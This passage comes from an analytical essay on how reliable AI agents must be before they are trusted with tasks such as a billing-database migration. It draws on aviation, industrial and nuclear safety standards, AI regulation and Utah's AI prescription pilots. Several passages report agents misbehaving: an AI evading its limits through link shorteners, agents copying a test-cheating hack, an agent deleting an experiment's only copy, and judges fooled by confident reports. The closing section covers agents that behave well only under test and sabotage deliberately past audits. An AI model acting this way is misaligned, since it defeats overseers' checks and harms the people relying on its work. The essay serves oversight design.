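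Each limit applies to one failure condition, such as the loss of all flight displays. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the one-in-a-billion limit comes from an overall goal of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. If a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, the limit for each is a hundredth of that total, or one per billion flight hours.

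An overseer could divide her budget in the same way. If she accepts one destroyed database in 1,000 billing migrations and can think of ten ways it could happen, an equal split allows each at most once in 10,000 migrations. But she can budget only for failures she has thought of. Few people, for example, would have listed link-shortening services as a hazard before Claude used them to get around its limits.

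The FAA requires that a catastrophe have a low calculated probability and, with narrow exceptions, that no single failure can cause one. By that second rule, the agent shouldn't hold a password that can delete both the billing database and its backup, however rarely it misuses passwords.

A backup can also break without anyone noticing until it is needed. For such hidden failures, the FAA accepts a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate multiplied by the time the failure can stay hidden. If a backup breaks once in 10,000 hours on average, the company would have to test it at least every 10 hours.

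### Failures per hour and failures per demand

IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic systems that protect people from dangerous equipment, for example by shutting down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. The standard defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), and engineers choose a level for each safety function according to how much the function has to reduce the risk. The ranges in the middle two columns below come from *Functional Safety*, a textbook chapter by Lundteigen (2026). The last column converts the upper hourly limit into reliability on an 8-hour task.

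| Level | Chance of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Reliability on an 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 99.992% |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 99.9992% |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 99.99992% |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 99.999992% |

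A demand is an occasion when the safety function has to act. Engineers use the per-demand range for functions they expect to need less than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown. They use the hourly range for functions that are needed more often or run continuously, as in much railway signalling.

The two ranges describe about the same danger when a function is needed once a year. A shutdown system that fails one time in ten will then fail to prevent an accident once in ten years, or about once in 88,000 hours, which is close to the hourly limit for SIL 1. If the plant needed the same system every day, the system would fail about 36 times a year. Judging danger from a failure rate per demand therefore also requires knowing how often the demands come.

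### Placing an agent on the scale

Suppose an agent completes 8-hour tasks with 99.9% reliability. If its hazard rate is constant, that rate is

$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.999}{8} \approx 1.25 \times 10^{-4}\ \text{per task hour}$$

This is 12.5 times the upper limit for SIL 1, the least demanding level. An agent with a half-life of 27 hours has a failure rate about 2,600 times that limit.

The comparison is rough, first because it uses task hours, while the standard counts real hours. If the agent finishes each 8-hour task in one hour and works around the clock, it fails about once per 1,000 real hours, 100 times the SIL 1 limit. If the company gives it one such task a month, it fails about once in 730,000 hours, within the SIL 1 range.

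The comparison also counts every failure, but the standard's limits apply only to dangerous ones. An agent that gives up halfway and leaves the database untouched has failed its task without doing damage. If one in 20 of the agent's failures does damage, the rate of damaging failures is about $6 \times 10^{-6}$ per task hour, again within the SIL 1 range.

A more basic difficulty is that SILs are meant for systems that step in when another system fails. An agent that migrates a database is more like the system whose failure they guard against. IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, doesn't let engineers assume that an ordinary control system will have a dangerous failure less often than once in 100,000 hours. They have to expect such failures and add protection against them.

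The same approach would work for the company. If its agent does 1,000 eight-hour migrations a year at 99.9% reliability, about one a year will fail. A safeguard that misses one failure in 200 would cut harmful failures to about one in 200 years, as long as it doesn't tend to miss the failures the agent is prone to. The safeguard's failure probability would put it in SIL 2, and the agent would not need a SIL.

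### Certifying software when tests fall short

Butler and Finelli's calculations show why no manufacturer can confirm a failure rate of one in a billion by testing. Regulators therefore look at how engineers built the software as well as how it performs.

For complex systems, the FAA accepts development assurance, in which the manufacturer writes down every requirement, checks that the list is correct and complete, and verifies that the design meets it. The worse the possible consequences of a failure, the more rigorous this work has to be. Under DO-178C, the aviation industry's software standard, testers of the most critical programs must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Software that passes isn't assigned a failure rate, and engineers judge its contribution to meeting the design target of one in a billion without measuring that contribution.

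The levels of IEC 61508 also depend on more than the failure rate, so a low enough rate wouldn't by itself qualify an agent for one. Lundteigen explains that the numerical limits leave out some kinds of failure and don't help engineers choose a design. Each level therefore comes with its own list of methods. For SIL 3 and SIL 4, for example, the standard strongly recommends automated checks of source code for error-prone constructions. An independent assessor also reviews the work before a plant starts up.

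Nuclear regulators are sceptical of claims that software is extremely reliable. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, a group of regulators and technical bodies from nine countries, set out its shared view in *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2022, since revised). Where a plant sets numerical targets, the group calls for "extreme caution" about any claim that one software-based system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Supporting even that figure at 99% confidence takes about 50,000 tests without a failure. The group recommends such tests where they are practicable, to supplement evidence about the development process, the product and the competence of the staff.

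Regulators give limited credit for redundancy. Four systems that each fail one time in ten would all fail once in 10,000 demands if their failures were independent. The task force forbids this argument because nobody can guarantee independence, and it requires the best achievable software in every system. It also suggests that when a plant needs two different safety systems and one uses a computer, the other could be a simple system without one. A company that has four mediocre agents check one another's migrations would be making the argument that the regulators reject.

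The task force's advice on complex control systems is easier to apply to agents. The task force recommends claiming little reliability for such systems and reducing risk through simple protection systems, which engineers can check thoroughly. For the migration, the agent would need only modest reliability, while the small program that makes the original database read-only would need very high reliability.

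This matters because a language model can hardly pass the other parts of certification. Lundteigen says the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, does not permit AI in safety functions, because a trained model's specification is implicit in its training data, nobody can review its workings as they would review code, and its behaviour is hard to predict. In 2024 the international standards bodies published a technical report on using AI in safety functions, which they are now developing into a formal standard. The nuclear task force says its positions apply to AI as they stand, so a model would have to meet the same requirements as any other software.

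Even in aviation, the system depends on people classifying failures correctly. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Each time, the software relied on a single faulty sensor. Boeing had rated unintended activation of this software as major rather than catastrophic, partly because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds.

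The FAA still considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. In its 2024 guidance, it asks manufacturers to verify that pilots will recognise a warning and can reasonably be expected to act in time. An overseer of an AI agent relies on the same kind of assumption when she rates a corrupted table as minor because a reviewer will catch it, but she can test her assumption by planting errors and checking whether the reviewer finds them.

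### What the rules for AI ask for

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess credit or help run critical infrastructure. These systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use and test each system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds. They choose these metrics and thresholds themselves, but must set them before testing and suit them to the system's purpose.

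The EU AI Act's requirements for human oversight are more specific. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be made aware of the tendency to trust it too much. The Act sets no minimum for how many errors they should catch.

The Act's bans on certain uses took effect in February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models in August 2025. Most high-risk requirements were originally due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, partly because the supporting technical standards were late. The Act sets no reliability threshold for the overseer to use, and the billing migration would probably not count as high-risk anyway.

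US standards work on agents is at an earlier stage. In 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, under which each organisation decides how much risk to tolerate. Pan and colleagues also describe a 2026 NIST draft on evaluating AI in a particular context. Under the draft, testers state their objectives, build evaluations that suit the context, take measurements and question the resulting evidence. Testers can use this procedure to find out how reliable a system is, but they still have to decide what result would be good enough.

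NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has asked the public for advice on the security of agents. In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and three colleagues asked for guidelines on how reliable agents must be in each setting, from customer service to healthcare, much as SILs depend on the consequences of failure. They also wanted companies to re-evaluate agents regularly, since a newer model is not always more reliable. They suggested 99.9% to 99.999% reliability for high-stakes autonomous work, but this is not a US standard.

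A company can be liable for its agent's mistakes even when the rules don't specify how reliable the agent must be. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. Liability gives companies a reason to set their own reliability threshold, but they find out whether it was strict enough only after someone complains.

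### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah has gone further than most places in tying an AI system's autonomy to how many of its cases have been checked. In October 2026, the state let Nolla Health start a pilot in which its AI issues new acne prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews each decision afterwards. After that, a physician checks a sample every week.

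According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Utah Office of AI Policy can legally agree to adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period. The agency that regulates the profession must also sign. The office stresses that such an agreement is not an endorsement of the technology. It hopes to collect evidence before deciding on lasting changes to the rules.

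The calculation for failure-free tests shows how much evidence each stage could supply. The table assumes that every decision is correct, that the cases are independent and that the physicians would notice any error.

| Correct decisions in a row | Highest error rate at 95% confidence | Reliability certified |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0%, or 1 in 34 | 97.0% |
| 500 | 0.6%, or 1 in 167 | 99.4% |
| 2,995 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% |

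The first stage is a weak test of reliability, because an AI that gets 1% of prescriptions wrong would complete it without an error 37% of the time. The main value of this stage is that a physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it. Each prescription the physician corrects still has to count as an AI failure.

In the second stage, the physician can only correct mistakes that have already reached a patient. If the true error rate were 3%, the highest rate plausible after 100 cases without an error, about 12 of the next 400 patients would get a wrong prescription. That may be acceptable for acne because the AI can choose only from a short list of creams and other treatments applied to the skin. The list excludes isotretinoin, an acne drug taken by mouth that can cause severe birth defects. Like the nuclear regulators, Utah has limited how much depends on the complex system.

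By the 500th patient, the evidence is good enough to certify 99% reliability if the physicians have found at most one error. An error rate of 0.6% would be in the SIL 2 range if it were a chance of failure per demand, but that range is for functions needed less than once a year. At 10,000 patients a year, 0.6% would mean 60 wrong prescriptions. If a doctor would need 15 minutes for each case, 0.6% per case is 2.4% per task hour, about the same as for an agent with a half-life of 27 hours.

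These figures depend on how carefully the physicians review the cases. A physician who sees the AI's choice first may accept it in doubtful cases. If the reviewers miss half of the errors, 500 apparently clean cases support a claim of only 98.8% reliability. The sample is also too small to test how the AI treats patients with rare conditions. If one patient in 10,000 has a condition that makes a usual treatment dangerous, the first 500 cases have only a 5% chance of including such a patient. Nolla could use made-up cases to test for these conditions.

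After the 500th patient, the size of the weekly sample determines how fast the evidence grows. With 20 checks a week, the physicians would need another 125 weeks to reach 2,995 clean cases, but the pilot lasts only one year, as Sunil reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (2026). To reach that number within a year, they would have to check at least 48 cases a week, and Nolla would have to leave the AI unchanged throughout. A small sample is also slow to reveal a decline. If an update raised the error rate to 1%, physicians checking 20 cases a week would take five or six weeks on average to find the first error.

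Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, handles both stages differently. The law firm Dinsmore's article *The Chatbot Will See You Now* says that a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, and that reviewers then check a random sample of about 10%. If all 250 are correct, the error rate for that class is at most 1.2% at 95% confidence. This is weaker evidence than 500 correct cases would give, but Doctronic must provide it separately for each class, so good results with blood-pressure drugs can't make up for mistakes with antidepressants. The number of later checks also grows with use. At 10,000 renewals a year, reviewers would check about 1,000, and if all were correct, the error rate would be at most 0.3% at the same confidence level.

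## How high the threshold should be for a given task

No standard specifies how reliable an agent must be before it may migrate a billing system, so the overseer has to set that threshold. She can start by comparing the benefit of a successful migration with the harm a failed one would do.

### The break-even formula

Let a successful run be worth $V$ and a failed one cost $L$, both compared with leaving the task undone. Running the agent costs $c$ either way. At reliability $R$, delegating the task gains $RV-(1-R)L-c$ on average, which is positive when

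$$R>\frac{L+c}{V+L}$$

An agent could draw a monthly sales chart that would otherwise take an employee an hour. A good chart is worth 60 dollars, a bad one costs 10 dollars of someone's time to spot and throw away, and each run costs 2 dollars. The threshold is a success rate of 12/70, or 17%, so even an agent that fails four times out of five is worth using.

By contrast, if the billing migration is worth 20,000 dollars and a corrupted database would cost 2 million, a failure costs 100 times the gain. The running cost hardly matters, and the threshold is 100/101, or about 99%. When the loss $L$ is much larger than the gain $V$, the allowed failure rate is roughly $V/L$, so each tenfold increase in $L$ adds another nine to the threshold.

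The threshold is only as accurate as the estimate of $L$. An overseer who thinks the loss from a failure is 10 times the gain from a success, when it is really 100 times, will set the threshold at 91%. If she then delegates to an agent that is 95% reliable, she will lose about four times $V$ per migration on average.

She also has to decide which reliability figure to compare with the threshold, because she never knows the true one. If losses add up, the right figure is the average chance of success given her evidence. If she starts with no knowledge of the hazard rate, 100 trial migrations without a failure bring this average to 100/101, just over 99%. Showing with 95% confidence that the true reliability is at least 99% takes about 300 such trials. The extra trials are worthwhile when a run of losses would do more harm than the sum of the individual losses.

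### Losses that can't be undone or that add up

Some single losses are too large to average out. Suppose each successful job makes a company 1% more valuable and a failure destroys 99% of its value. The loss is 99 times the gain, so the formula sets the threshold at 99%. But after 99 successes and one failure, the company would have less than 3% of its original value. Making up for one such failure takes 463 successes, so the threshold should be 99.8%. If a failure destroyed the whole company, no number of successes would make up for it.

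Smaller losses can add up over many tasks. If the company can absorb each failure, this doesn't change the threshold, because the gains add up too. But if one failure would be disastrous and the overseer accepts a 1% chance of it over 1,000 tasks, the agent must be 99.999% reliable on each task.

Losses can also grow faster than the number of tasks when agents build on one another's unreviewed work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this with the average cost per action when a share $a$ of actions goes unreviewed:

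$$c_r(1-a)+ha(1+\beta a)$$

Here $c_r$ is the cost of reviewing one action, $h$ is the expected harm from an unreviewed one, and $\beta$ measures how strongly errors spread. If errors don't spread, the overseer should review every action when $h$ exceeds $c_r$ and none otherwise. If they spread, she should review some actions even when $h$ is below $c_r$. In the source's examples, she should review about a fifth of actions when the expected harm is roughly a third of the review cost, and almost all of them when it is 80% of that cost.

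### What checkpoints change

An agent with a half-life of 27 hours completes a 40-hour migration about 36% of the time, if its hazard rate is constant. The overseer can raise this rate by dividing the work into ten 4-hour segments with a checkpoint after each. The agent gets a segment right with probability $p=0.5^{4/27}$, or 90%. If a check rejects a segment, the agent redoes it from a saved copy of the previous state until the check accepts it.

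Let the check catch a share $d$ of failures and never reject correct work. An accepted segment is then correct with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)(1-d)}$$

With $d$ at 95%, each segment is correct 99.5% of the time, and all ten are correct 95% of the time. The agent does about 44 hours of work on average instead of 40.

The table compares two alternatives at different detection rates. One is to redo the whole 40-hour job until it passes a final check, and the other is to divide a job ten times as long into 4-hour segments.

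| Failures caught | 40 hours, in segments | 40 hours, checked only at the end | 400 hours, in segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 36% | practically none |
| 20% | 44% | 41% | practically none |
| 50% | 59% | 53% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 81% | 74% | 12% |
| 95% | 95% | 92% | 58% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

For the 40-hour migration, most of the gain comes from the check itself. With 95% detection, a single check at the end does nearly as well as checkpoints, although the agent then works about 103 hours on average because it starts over after each rejection. Checkpoints matter far more on longer jobs. The agent would almost never complete a 400-hour job in one go, so nearly every job that passed a final check would be a failure the check had missed. Even with 99% detection, only 0.3% of the accepted jobs would be correct.

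Making the segments shorter than four hours adds little. With very short segments, the check in effect multiplies the hazard rate by $1-d$, where $d$ is the detection rate. At 95% detection, the half-life grows twentyfold, from 27 hours to 540.

Whether 95% is enough depends on how much is lost when the task fails. If the loss from a failed migration is 100 times the gain from a successful one, the overseer needs a check that catches about 99.1% of failures. If a read-only copy of the original database limits the loss to five times the gain, the threshold for the whole job is 83%, and a check that catches 83% of failures is enough.

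The calculation assumes that each attempt at a segment is independent of earlier ones. This is optimistic, because repeated runs in METR's data mostly had the same outcome. In the extreme case, the agent always fails at about one segment in ten and always succeeds at the rest. It then resubmits the segments it can't do until the check misses a failure, so the migration succeeds 36% of the time, the same as with no check. If retries are limited so that a person takes over after three rejections and does the segment correctly, the chance of success rises to 87%.

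It also assumes that redoing a segment does no harm. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested this by having an agent record an invoice through an unreliable tool. When the faults were most severe, an agent that retried after every error recorded duplicate invoices in 76% of runs, compared with 20% for an agent that first checked whether the invoice already existed.

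Restoring a saved copy doesn't undo an agent's changes to systems the copy doesn't cover. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent that was supposed to ask a colleague a question. It renamed its own account to the colleague's name, sent the question to someone else, and waited for a reply until the run ended. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have left the account renamed. Of the 95 failed runs they studied, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35. In many of the others, the fault lay in a plan that the agent would have followed again.

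### How many failures real checks catch

Measured detection rates are well below 95%. The checker in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) rejected 61% of failed runs on retail tasks and 17% of correct ones. If every checkpoint had those rates, the 40-hour migration would succeed 61% of the time.

*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) reports a detection rate of only about 20% for a spreadsheet checker at a company that sells AI agents. The checker, a small model trained for the purpose, raised the score by 1.5 percentage points by rescuing 6 of 400 tasks. When the model that had made the spreadsheets checked them instead, it rescued only two. The numbers are tiny, and the company was testing its own product, but the results fit the common advice not to let an agent check its own work.

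To find out why failures get through, Wang and colleagues had an AI model read each of their 95 runs in full and record where the error began. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A checker that reads the record for contradictions could therefore catch many failures that agents now overlook. But if the errors in the other 28% left no trace in the record, the checker would miss them. If it detected 72% of errors, the migration would succeed about 74% of the time. To do better, the checker would have to use information from outside the record, for example by recalculating invoices from the original database.

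AI models are poor at finding where a long run went wrong. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested six leading models on runs in which people had marked the first mistake. The best model found it in 27% of software runs and 32% of computer-use runs. A checker at a checkpoint only has to notice that something is wrong. The models did better at that, but each tended either to reject good runs or to accept bad ones.

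Rahman and colleagues trained a small checker, Scout, that located mistakes better than the much larger models. When they used it to choose among several runs of the same task, success rose from 82% to 90% on a test of computer use, but only from 76% to 78% on a software test.

A checker should also see the work without the agent's account of it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that AI judges took confident closing messages as evidence that the task was done, even when the agent had changed nothing. Automated tests cover only what someone thought to test. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes that had passed a benchmark's tests. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and could not respond to feedback, so current agents may do better.

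A run can also produce a correct result and still do harm. Rahman and colleagues examined one run, counted as a success by the benchmark, in which an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to make room before finishing its task.

### Whether extra agents can supply the reliability

If one checker misses too much, the overseer could add more agents. The best evidence for this approach comes from Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs, in a version that takes more than a million moves. It gave each move to separate agents, which voted until one answer was $k$ votes ahead. If each vote is independently correct with probability $p$ and there is only one wrong alternative, the correct answer wins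 with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With a 1% error rate per vote, requiring a four-vote lead gives about a 99% chance of completing a million moves without an error. Unreliable agents can therefore do extremely long work reliably when every step is tiny and the correct answer is always the most common one. The puzzle also came with a fixed strategy for the agents to follow, whereas in a billing migration somebody has to decide whether an empty balance field means zero or unknown. If most agents guess wrong, voting makes the error almost certain.

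Leading models also tend to be wrong about the same things. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI judge which of two answers was better. Each was right about 92% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right 98% of the time, but it was right only 93%. The models made the same error 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors.

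Hossain and colleagues got more independent judgements by adding weaker open-weight models to a panel of six leading ones. But on one of their two tests, this mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the three leading models alone. An overseer who wants independence without losing accuracy would do better with a different kind of check, such as a program that compares totals.

Extra agents can make one another less reliable. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one incorrect test, which they could pass only by cheating. The instructions forbade this and told agents to report tasks they couldn't complete. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Among agents in teams who could read their teammates' work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat pass the automatic check.

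Rejecting the cheat didn't fully stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat copied it. In the checkpoint calculation, $p$ would therefore fall after a failure, even if the check caught it. If copying raised the failure rate of every segment from 10% to 34%, the migration would come out right only 78% of the time, even with a check that catches 95% of failures.

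The experiments are a harsh test, because honest work could never pass and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 2 after two warnings from honest teammates. But a warning was much less effective once the check had accepted the cheat. An overseer can therefore let agents see only work that has passed hidden tests, though Vaid didn't test whether removing rejected work stops cheating from spreading.

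### Long tasks that are easy to check

Agents can already do very long jobs when the work is easy to check. In March 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated a 50% horizon of between a month and several years for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It put this at about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks. The essay also reports on two projects that would each take a person 3 to 30 years. Agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, with bugs, missing features and poor code quality.

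The agents managed this by writing tests and then correcting their work until it passed. A check that catches 95% of failures would lengthen the half-life by the same factor of 20, so the estimate is plausible. But Redwood Research expected the 90% horizon at the end of 2026 to be only hours or days, even with a 50% horizon of years. If the hazard rate were constant, the 90% horizon would be about 15% of the 50% horizon, or months. So the agents' own tests probably don't catch the remaining failures, such as a poor choice about what to build.

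In the billing migration, an agent could reliably do the part that a program can check, even if that part would take a human months. The overseer should give a person the decisions that need judgement, such as which of two conflicting customer records is right.

### Five ways to set a threshold

The simplest proposal is to set one minimum success rate for all delegated work, such as 99.9%. This protects against an overseer who underestimates the harm a failure would do. But it would rule out delegating the sales chart to a less reliable agent, even though that task needs only 17%, and it would still be too low for a task that could ruin the company. The minimum also has to specify a task length, because 99.9% on each one-hour stretch means only about 96% over 40 hours.

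A second proposal is parity with humans. Suppose a person would do the job with reliability $R_h$ at a cost of $H$. The agent is the better choice when

$$R>R_h-\frac{H-c}{V+L}$$

Suppose an engineer would succeed at the $20,000 migration 95% of the time and cost $6,000, while the agent would cost $50. If a failure costs $10,000, the agent needs to be only 75% reliable to match the engineer's expected value, because it is so much cheaper. If a failure costs $2 million, it needs to be 94.7% reliable, almost the same as the engineer. But the company would then lose about $87,000 on average with either one, so matching the engineer is the right test only if the migration has to happen anyway.

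Thresholds by severity follow the break-even formula more closely, since $L$ varies more between tasks than the formula's other terms. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, suggest tolerating a 10% failure rate for reading files and writing documentation, 5% for ordinary commands, and 2% for changes to business logic. They would never let an agent delete a repository or change access rights unattended, however good its record. Rabanser and colleagues likewise treat serious harm as a separate hard limit. Besides severity, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists how hard the result is to check and whether its effects can be undone, and both can change the threshold a great deal.

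Rabanser and colleagues also recommend that required reliability rise with autonomy, because a person who reviews the agent's work can catch its failures. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, make this a design rule for four levels of autonomy, with a higher pass mark and more tests at each, but leave the numbers to the engineers. The break-even formula can supply them. If a reviewer catches a share $d$ of failures before they do harm, and $c$ now includes the cost of the review, the threshold becomes

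$$R>\frac{(1-d)L+c}{V+(1-d)L}$$

When a failure costs 100 times the gain from a success and the other costs are small, a reviewer who catches 95% of failures lowers the threshold from 99% to 83%. One who catches 61% lowers it only to 97.5%. An overseer who wants to rely on review therefore has to measure what share of failures her reviewers catch.

The last proposal is to widen an agent's autonomy after a series of clean runs, as Utah does with its acne prescriptions. A common rule of thumb is ten. But as Taneja and Weber point out, ten clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of 26% at 95% confidence. Their own tolerances of 10%, 5% and 2% would require 29, 59 and 149 clean runs, respectively.

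Even a long clean record may be misleading if it comes from supervised work, because widening the agent's autonomy removes the supervisor. Testing each kind of work separately also creates more chances for a mistake. If an agent is bad at all 100 kinds of work it is tested on, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing it, it will almost certainly pass at least one.

### Agents that behave well only when tested

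All these thresholds are based on the assumption that failures are accidental. An agent with its own aims might behave well in tests and then fail deliberately in real use, when failing would best serve those aims. Its test results would then be a poor guide to its reliability in use, and estimates of the average harm from a failure would also be wrong.

Suppose an agent fails in one job out of 1,000, and the average failure loses 100 times the gain $V$ from a success. Its reliability of 99.9% is well above the threshold of 99%, and the expected loss from failures is a tenth of $V$ per job. Now suppose the agent fails equally often but chooses to fail on jobs where failure loses 10,000 times the gain. The expected loss rises to ten times $V$ per job, with no change in reliability. Checkpoints would also give less protection, because an agent that can predict what they will miss can fail only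 in those ways.

Rabanser and colleagues accept part of this objection. They note that an agent can be consistent and robust while pursuing goals its user doesn't share, and they want reliability tests to complement human oversight. Their reply is fair but limited. The threshold still rules out some bad choices, because an agent that too often corrupts databases by accident is unfit for the migration whatever its aims.

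Another reply is that people routinely delegate to others whose interests differ from theirs. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) gives the example of a financial adviser who charges fees the client would rather not pay. It proposes weighing uncertainty about an agent's values together with its competence. For the migration, the overseer could multiply the chance of deliberate sabotage by the harm it would do, then subtract the result from the expected gain. But if the harm would be 10,000 times the gain, even a 1 in 10,000 chance of sabotage cancels the benefit of a success. She has no good way to show that the chance is smaller, because an agent that behaves well only in tests would also pass them. The same paper finds that trusting an agent with every kind of decision requires near-perfect alignment, which is a reason to delegate specific tasks instead.

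Random audits of live work give some protection, mainly against agents that sabotage often. If reviewers closely examine 5% of real jobs and always recognise sabotage, an agent that sabotages every job has a 95% chance of being caught within 59 jobs. But an agent that waits to sabotage one especially valuable job has a 95% chance of escaping the audit.

The most convincing reply is to limit the harm any failure can do, whether accidental or deliberate. If the agent can write only to a copy, has no internet access and never sees the administrator's password, the worst outcome may be a bad copy, a loss five times as large as the gain. The break-even threshold of 83% then holds even if the agent chooses the worst moment to fail, provided it fails no more often in real use than in tests. If it fails more often, each failure still does no more harm than that. The limit has to cover the finished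 work as well, since an agent could hide a flaw in the new billing code that does harm only after the company starts using it. If the overseer can't limit the damage this way, she shouldn't hand over the job just because the agent has a clean test record.
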